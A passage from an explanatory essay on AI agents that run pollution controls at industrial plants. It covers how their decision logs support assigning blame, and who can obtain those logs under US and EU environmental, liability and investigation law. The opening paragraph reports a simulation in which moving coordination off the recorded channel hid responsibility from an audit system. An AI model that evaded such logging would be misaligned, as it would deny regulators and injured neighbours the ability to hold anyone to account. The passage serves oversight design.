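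Du and Chen broke this assumption by moving 31% of the coordination between participants off the recorded channel, which made 15.7% of the responsibility invisible. Audita still did not blame anyone wrongly in any of the 1,200 trials, but it could no longer fully clear anyone. A plant could reduce the problem by having its sensors and local controllers send signed messages through the recorded channel, so that the drop in steam pressure would at least appear in the log. All this evidence comes from simulations and software agents. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or in a working factory.

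The method also requires the harm to occur at a definite moment, so it does not cover damage that builds up gradually. It could not analyse the 26 weekly ammonia cuts, none of which broke the hourly limit, unless somebody had also set a limit on the gradual rise in emissions.

Limits and duties of this kind matter as much as the log. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the verdict on who was at fault flipped in 69.8% of cases. A company that writes its own agent's rules can therefore strongly influence what the log can later prove against it. For example, all 26 cuts would comply with a rule against changing the ammonia flow by more than 3 kg/h in an hour. A regulator who wants the log to help settle blame would need to put the duties in the plant's permit before the agent takes control, including a limit on how far emissions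 may drift over several months.

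## Who may see the log?

A permit limit on slow increases in pollution does little good if nobody outside the company can read the log entries that would show such an increase. Regulators, accident investigators, injured people and neighbours each have a different legal route to a plant's records. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for conventional equipment, so how the rules apply to an AI agent's log is partly a matter of interpretation.

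### Regulators

American air regulators have some of the widest powers to obtain records. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act (*Recordkeeping, inspections, monitoring, and entry*) allows the EPA to order the owner of an emission source to keep records, install monitors and supply other information that the agency reasonably requires. Inspectors may also enter the site and copy records. A company can ask the agency not to publish confidential information, but it can't refuse to hand it over.

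The EPA can send the same kind of order to manufacturers of process or pollution-control equipment, and to anyone it believes has the information it needs. The vendor of an AI agent would probably fall into the last group even if a court decided that software is not equipment.

Section 114 specifically mentions records of control-equipment settings for cases where it is impractical to measure emissions directly. A plant with a good stack monitor might therefore object to an order to log its ammonia settings, though the EPA could rely on its general power to require reasonable information. The EPA would need to issue the order before the AI agent takes control, because an order can't recover entries that were never made.

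The EU's AI Act gives the authorities that enforce it access to the logs of high-risk systems, but a pollution regulator would usually have to rely on the plant's permit or national environmental law to see them.

### Accident investigators

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has similar powers, but its *Legislative Authority* limits them to accidental releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. After such a release, the board can subpoena witnesses and evidence, enter the site, and inspect the records and controls there. It can also use the EPA's information-gathering powers, so it could seek information from a vendor as well as the plant operator.

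The hour at 6.7 ppm in the ammonia example and the 26 weekly cuts would not qualify, because they did not involve an accident of that kind. The regulator is responsible for pollution that builds up slowly.

### Injured people

Someone who wants compensation normally has to go to court, and the company may hold most of the evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will soon make such claims easier. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

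Suppose an AI agent opens the wrong vent at a chemical plant, and the escaping chlorine damages a neighbour's lungs. If she sues the vendor and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the log contained a million coded entries.

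If the vendor does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective, though the vendor can try to prove otherwise. The neighbour also has to prove her injury and its cause, but once she has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

Even after full disclosure, she may be unable to work out from the log why the agent opened the vent. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume what she has shown to be likely, again subject to rebuttal.

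The directive has large gaps for environmental harm. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a fish farm could not claim for lost stock. A town could not claim for damage to its river either. Both would need to use other laws.

The log may also be deleted before the neighbour sues. She has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could expire long before she does so. A vendor that had lawfully deleted the log could argue that it had not failed to disclose anything, because the log was no longer "at the defendant's disposal". If a court accepted this, the neighbour would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

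In the United States, claimants usually obtain company records through pre-trial discovery, with mixed results, as the dispute over Tesla's missing crash file showed.

### Neighbours and the public

Neighbours who have not suffered an injury usually have to ask a public authority for the records. In the United States, information that the EPA obtains under section 114 is public unless a company shows that publishing it would reveal trade secrets. Emission data are public even then. But public access covers only what the EPA has collected, so the public cannot see a log that never leaves the plant.

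In Europe, the public's right to environmental information comes from the 1998 Aarhus Convention and EU Directive 2003/4/EC. Under the convention's text, as reproduced by vLex, authorities may protect confidential business information but must disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

The EU directive lists eight kinds of harm that can justify refusing a request. Dataharvest (2021), a conference for investigative journalists, highlighted that five of them, including harm to commercial confidentiality, do not apply to requests for information on emissions. Authorities can still refuse these requests to protect public security, the course of justice or intellectual property. A vendor that could not keep its agent's log private as a business secret might therefore claim that the log is intellectual property.

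Most companies have no duty to answer such requests themselves, but some privately owned utilities do. In a 2013 ruling on a British case about private water companies, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that a company counts as a public authority if national law gives it special powers that ordinary companies lack, or if a public body effectively controls how it provides its services. A waterworks that uses an AI agent might therefore have to answer its neighbours directly, while a refinery normally would not.

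### Are an agent's decisions emission data?

No US court appears to have ruled on whether an AI agent's decisions about pollution control count as emission data. The closest cases concern conventional lead smelters.

The federal definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers information "necessary to determine" the amount, concentration and other characteristics of what a plant emitted or was authorised to emit. For authorised emissions, it includes a description of how the plant operates, but only as far as that is needed to determine those characteristics. A company that wants to keep its agent's decisions private would argue that they are not needed for this, because the stack monitor already measures the pollution.

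In 1982, a lawyer for people who blamed a neighbourhood lead smelter for their injuries asked the EPA for information about the smelter's owner, RSR. The agency decided to release descriptions of RSR's Dallas plant. It argued that nobody measured the smelter's emissions continuously, and that the only practical way to calculate them was to compare what went into the plant with what came out. Without ruling that the documents were secret, the judge sent the decision back because the EPA had not explained why other methods, such as more frequent testing, would not work (*RSR Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1984).

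The Environmental Law Reporter's *RSR Corp. v. Browner* (1997) describes a later case that RSR lost, over a smelter in New York State. The case involved water pollution, for which the law has a similar rule. The limit was set in pounds of pollutant per million pounds of lead produced, so nobody could check compliance without knowing how much lead the plant made. The appeals court held that the production figures were public, even if they were confidential business information.

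The EPA's list of emission data gives some support to companies that want to keep their logs confidential. EPA (2025) was still sending out its information requests with a 1991 list of items that always count as emission data. The list includes the concentration, rate and duration of a release, but not the settings of pollution controls or the reasons for changing them. The agency decides case by case whether anything else counts.

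Greenhouse-gas reporting follows a similar approach. The EPA's *Confidentiality Determinations for Data Required Under the Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2011) excluded operating characteristics from emission data if they were not inputs to an emission equation. EPA (2015) recounts the agency's proposal to classify the inputs themselves as emission data. Ammonia flow could therefore be public at a plant that uses it to calculate emissions but confidential at one that measures emissions directly.

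These are the arguments that each side might make about the ammonia entry:

| Field | Argument for public access | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Stack average of 6.7 ppm | It is the concentration released | None with much force |
| Ammonia flow of 24 kg/h | It helps to estimate emissions if the stack monitor fails | The monitor was working |
| Overdue calibration | It helps to judge whether the agent had accurate readings | This analyser does not measure what leaves the stack |
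| Limit of 3 kg/h on changes | It may be part of what the permit authorises | The company may have set it voluntarily |
| Agent's proposal of 25 kg/h | It helps to explain the rise in emissions | Nobody needs it to determine how much the plant emitted |

The proposal is the hardest field to bring within the definition, although neighbours would learn the most about the agent from it. A regulator could improve neighbours' chances of seeing it by writing the permit with the 1997 case in mind. For example, if the permit limited the agent's total cuts to the ammonia over six months, nobody could check compliance without a record of those cuts. The company could still argue that a limit on decisions is not a limit on emissions.

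The case for disclosure is also stronger when the stack monitor has a gap in its data. If a plant claims the lower substitute values for the missing hours because its ammonia system was working, its control records help determine the reported emissions.

The log of a new AI agent may have extra protection from disclosure. Information about research projects, and about products that companies intend to sell or use commercially but have not yet, counts as emission data only as far as the EPA needs it to disclose whether a plant complied or to show whether a standard is achievable. A company might use this exception to keep most of a pilot project's log private.

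European law is similarly open to argument. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 23 November 2016* (2016), in a case about pesticides and biocides, interpreted information on emissions broadly, to include their nature, composition, quantity, date and place. In a companion case on the same day, the court also included information that lets the public check whether an official assessment of emissions is correct, but held that information does not qualify merely because it is linked to emissions. Neighbours might therefore obtain evidence that an analyser was unreliable, but have more difficulty obtaining a proposal that the safety check rejected.

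### When the vendor holds the evidence

A right to see the log is of little use if the company doesn't have it. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot warns that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the settings, or the later processing that shaped the result. The article's examples come from hiring, lending and customer service, but a plant that rents its AI agent from a vendor could have the same problem.

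At the ammonia plant, the operator would have the sensor readings, the command, the valve position and the stack average. If the agent ran in the vendor's data centre, the vendor might have the only record of the model version and random seed. If the vendor's software also applied the limit, the vendor might have the only record of the agent's original proposal too. The permit would still make the operator responsible for the 6.7 ppm. Without the vendor's record, the operator could show that the valve stuck, but not that the agent had proposed an even lower flow than the one it commanded.

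The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers and certain other suppliers liable, but generally not a company that merely uses the product. If an AI agent runs on a plant's own servers, an injured neighbour could sue the vendor and find that the plant operator has the log. She would then need another legal way to get it from the operator. If the operator developed the agent for its own use, it counts as a manufacturer, so she could sue the company most likely to have the evidence.

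Under the directive, a vendor also remains responsible for software updates within its control. It can't avoid liability just by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, so it has good reason to keep a record of every update.

Contracts can require vendors to keep and share their records, but an operator may discover only after an accident that the vendor did not comply. It would be safer for the vendor's system to send the proposal, model version and random seed with each command, signed so that the vendor could not later deny sending them. The plant's recorder would store this information before the command took effect, and the local controller would reject any command that arrived without it. The operator would then have all of these records but still lack a copy of the model.

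### Trade secrets, security and workers' privacy

A year of an agent's settings might show competitors how a plant makes its product and how much it produces. RSR told the appeals court in 1997 that the firm requesting its production figures had no legitimate environmental interest and wanted to harm RSR's business. The court still upheld the release of the figures.

This objection is much weaker when a regulator wants to read the log without publishing it. EPA keeps confidential papers in locked storage, limits who can read them, and requires staff to return them the same day. A company that objects to publication has to explain how it has protected the information and how disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

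A regulator could not rule on confidentiality claims one entry at a time, because an agent's log would have over a million entries a year. In 2011, EPA expected reports from more than 10,000 companies and other reporters, covering over 1,900 kinds of data. It made most confidentiality decisions by category, although some companies wanted to argue each claim separately. A regulator handling an agent's log would also need to decide in advance which fields are public. It might publish stack readings immediately, release ammonia flows after a year and keep the model's internal settings confidential.

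Security is a better reason to limit public access. An attacker could learn from a log which readings trigger an interlock, or how far a valve can move before an alarm sounds. The US Congress made chemical plants' risk management plans public, but in 1999 it restricted access to their worst-case accident scenarios because it feared that terrorists would use them. A regulator could likewise publish an agent's past commands but withhold alarm limits that are still in use. Neighbours could then see what the agent did, though not always how close it came to triggering a shutdown.

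The log also contains information about the people who work with the agent. Over a year, it could show who overrides the agent most often and how quickly each operator responds to alarms. Managers might use this to discipline staff, who could become reluctant to intervene. Sharif's draft format allows a pseudonym in place of a name. An outside party could keep the list that links pseudonyms to names and reveal a name only when an investigation needs it.

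Workers may also want access. An engineer accused of opening the wrong valve would benefit from an entry showing that the agent had opened it. The CSB's statute gives employees and their representatives the right to take part in CSB inspections, so they would not have to rely on their employer's account of what the investigators found.

### Opening three entries out of a thousand

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a way to let an auditor read selected entries while the rest stay private. Their recorder encrypts the contents of every entry and leaves a few details readable, such as the time and the tool that the agent used. The keys come from a single master secret:

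Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch identifier)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, entry identifier)

Here Kₜ is the key for batch t, and kₜ,ᵢ is the key for entry i in that batch. HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, and nobody knows a feasible way to reverse it. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys, which do not open the other 997. The auditor can then hash each decrypted entry and compare it with the hash in the anchored log, so the company can't substitute an altered version.

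According to the paper, anyone who obtains a batch key can open every entry in that batch. With 100 entries per batch, a court that demanded the batch keys for three entries in different batches would expose 300 entries. The scheme therefore protects confidentiality when the company and the auditor cooperate, but not when a court orders the company to hand over broader keys. This may matter less at a plant, where 100 decisions cover only 50 minutes and an investigator would often want the whole hour anyway.

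The company holds the master secret, which is a bigger problem for accountability because nobody could read the entries if the company lost or destroyed it. According to the paper, access to the contents needs a separate agreement. A regulator could require the company to deposit the master secret with whoever holds the outside copy of the log, although a court might then order that party to disclose both.

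The auditor also needs to choose which entries to open. If the company picked three of the 26 ammonia cuts, each would look harmless. The readable times and tool names help the auditor choose, but they don't show which decisions were dangerous.

Each key opens a whole entry, so an auditor who needs only the calibration note also sees the ammonia flow. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work. With these, a company could prove that a change stayed below 3 kg/h without revealing the flow.

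### Should investigators' findings stay out of court?

Safety investigators need people to admit mistakes, and people may say less if a lawyer can later use their words against them. Aviation limits the use of investigation records for this reason. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings outside the accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

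American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A judge can let one side in a lawsuit obtain a cockpit voice recording only after reviewing it in private and deciding that a fair trial requires it.

Congress modelled the CSB on the NTSB, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments*, and likewise barred its findings from lawsuits for damages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony by Employees in Legal Proceedings* (2001), CSB staff can testify about facts they learned first-hand if those facts are not reasonably available elsewhere, but they can't give opinions. In private lawsuits for damages, current staff may testify only once per investigation, outside the courtroom, and only after the CSB has published its report. After the Monaca explosion, a claimant would have had to wait 15 months for that testimony.

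These restrictions can shield a company from the best available analysis of its mistakes. If the Monaca explosion had injured the contractor beside the furnace, the contractor's lawyers could not have used the CSB's finding that all 11 safeguards depended on people following procedures in a lawsuit for damages. They would have had to hire experts to establish it again.

The CSB rules also give individual witnesses limited protection. The statutory bar covers lawsuits for damages, where the defendant is often a company, but not criminal trials, where an individual may face prison. CSB staff can give factual evidence in criminal cases with the agency's permission. Encouraging witnesses to speak openly is not among the stated reasons for restricting staff testimony, which include saving staff time and preserving the agency's impartiality.

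However, the statute does not bar the company's own records from court. Records the CSB obtains are public unless a company shows that publishing them is likely to cause it substantial competitive harm. This exception does not cover release or emissions data. An injured person can therefore try to obtain the original log and have an independent expert analyse it.

The argument about candour applies only partly to an AI agent's log. A recorder built to store every command will do so even if a court might read them, but the company might design it to store less unless the permit lists the required fields. Operators' comments need more protection, because someone who suspects that an analyser is wrong should be able to write that down without fear of losing their job. Courts could have ordinary access to the readings, proposals and commands, so that the company could not withhold its agent's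 decisions. A judge could review the operators' comments in private before any are released, as with cockpit recordings.
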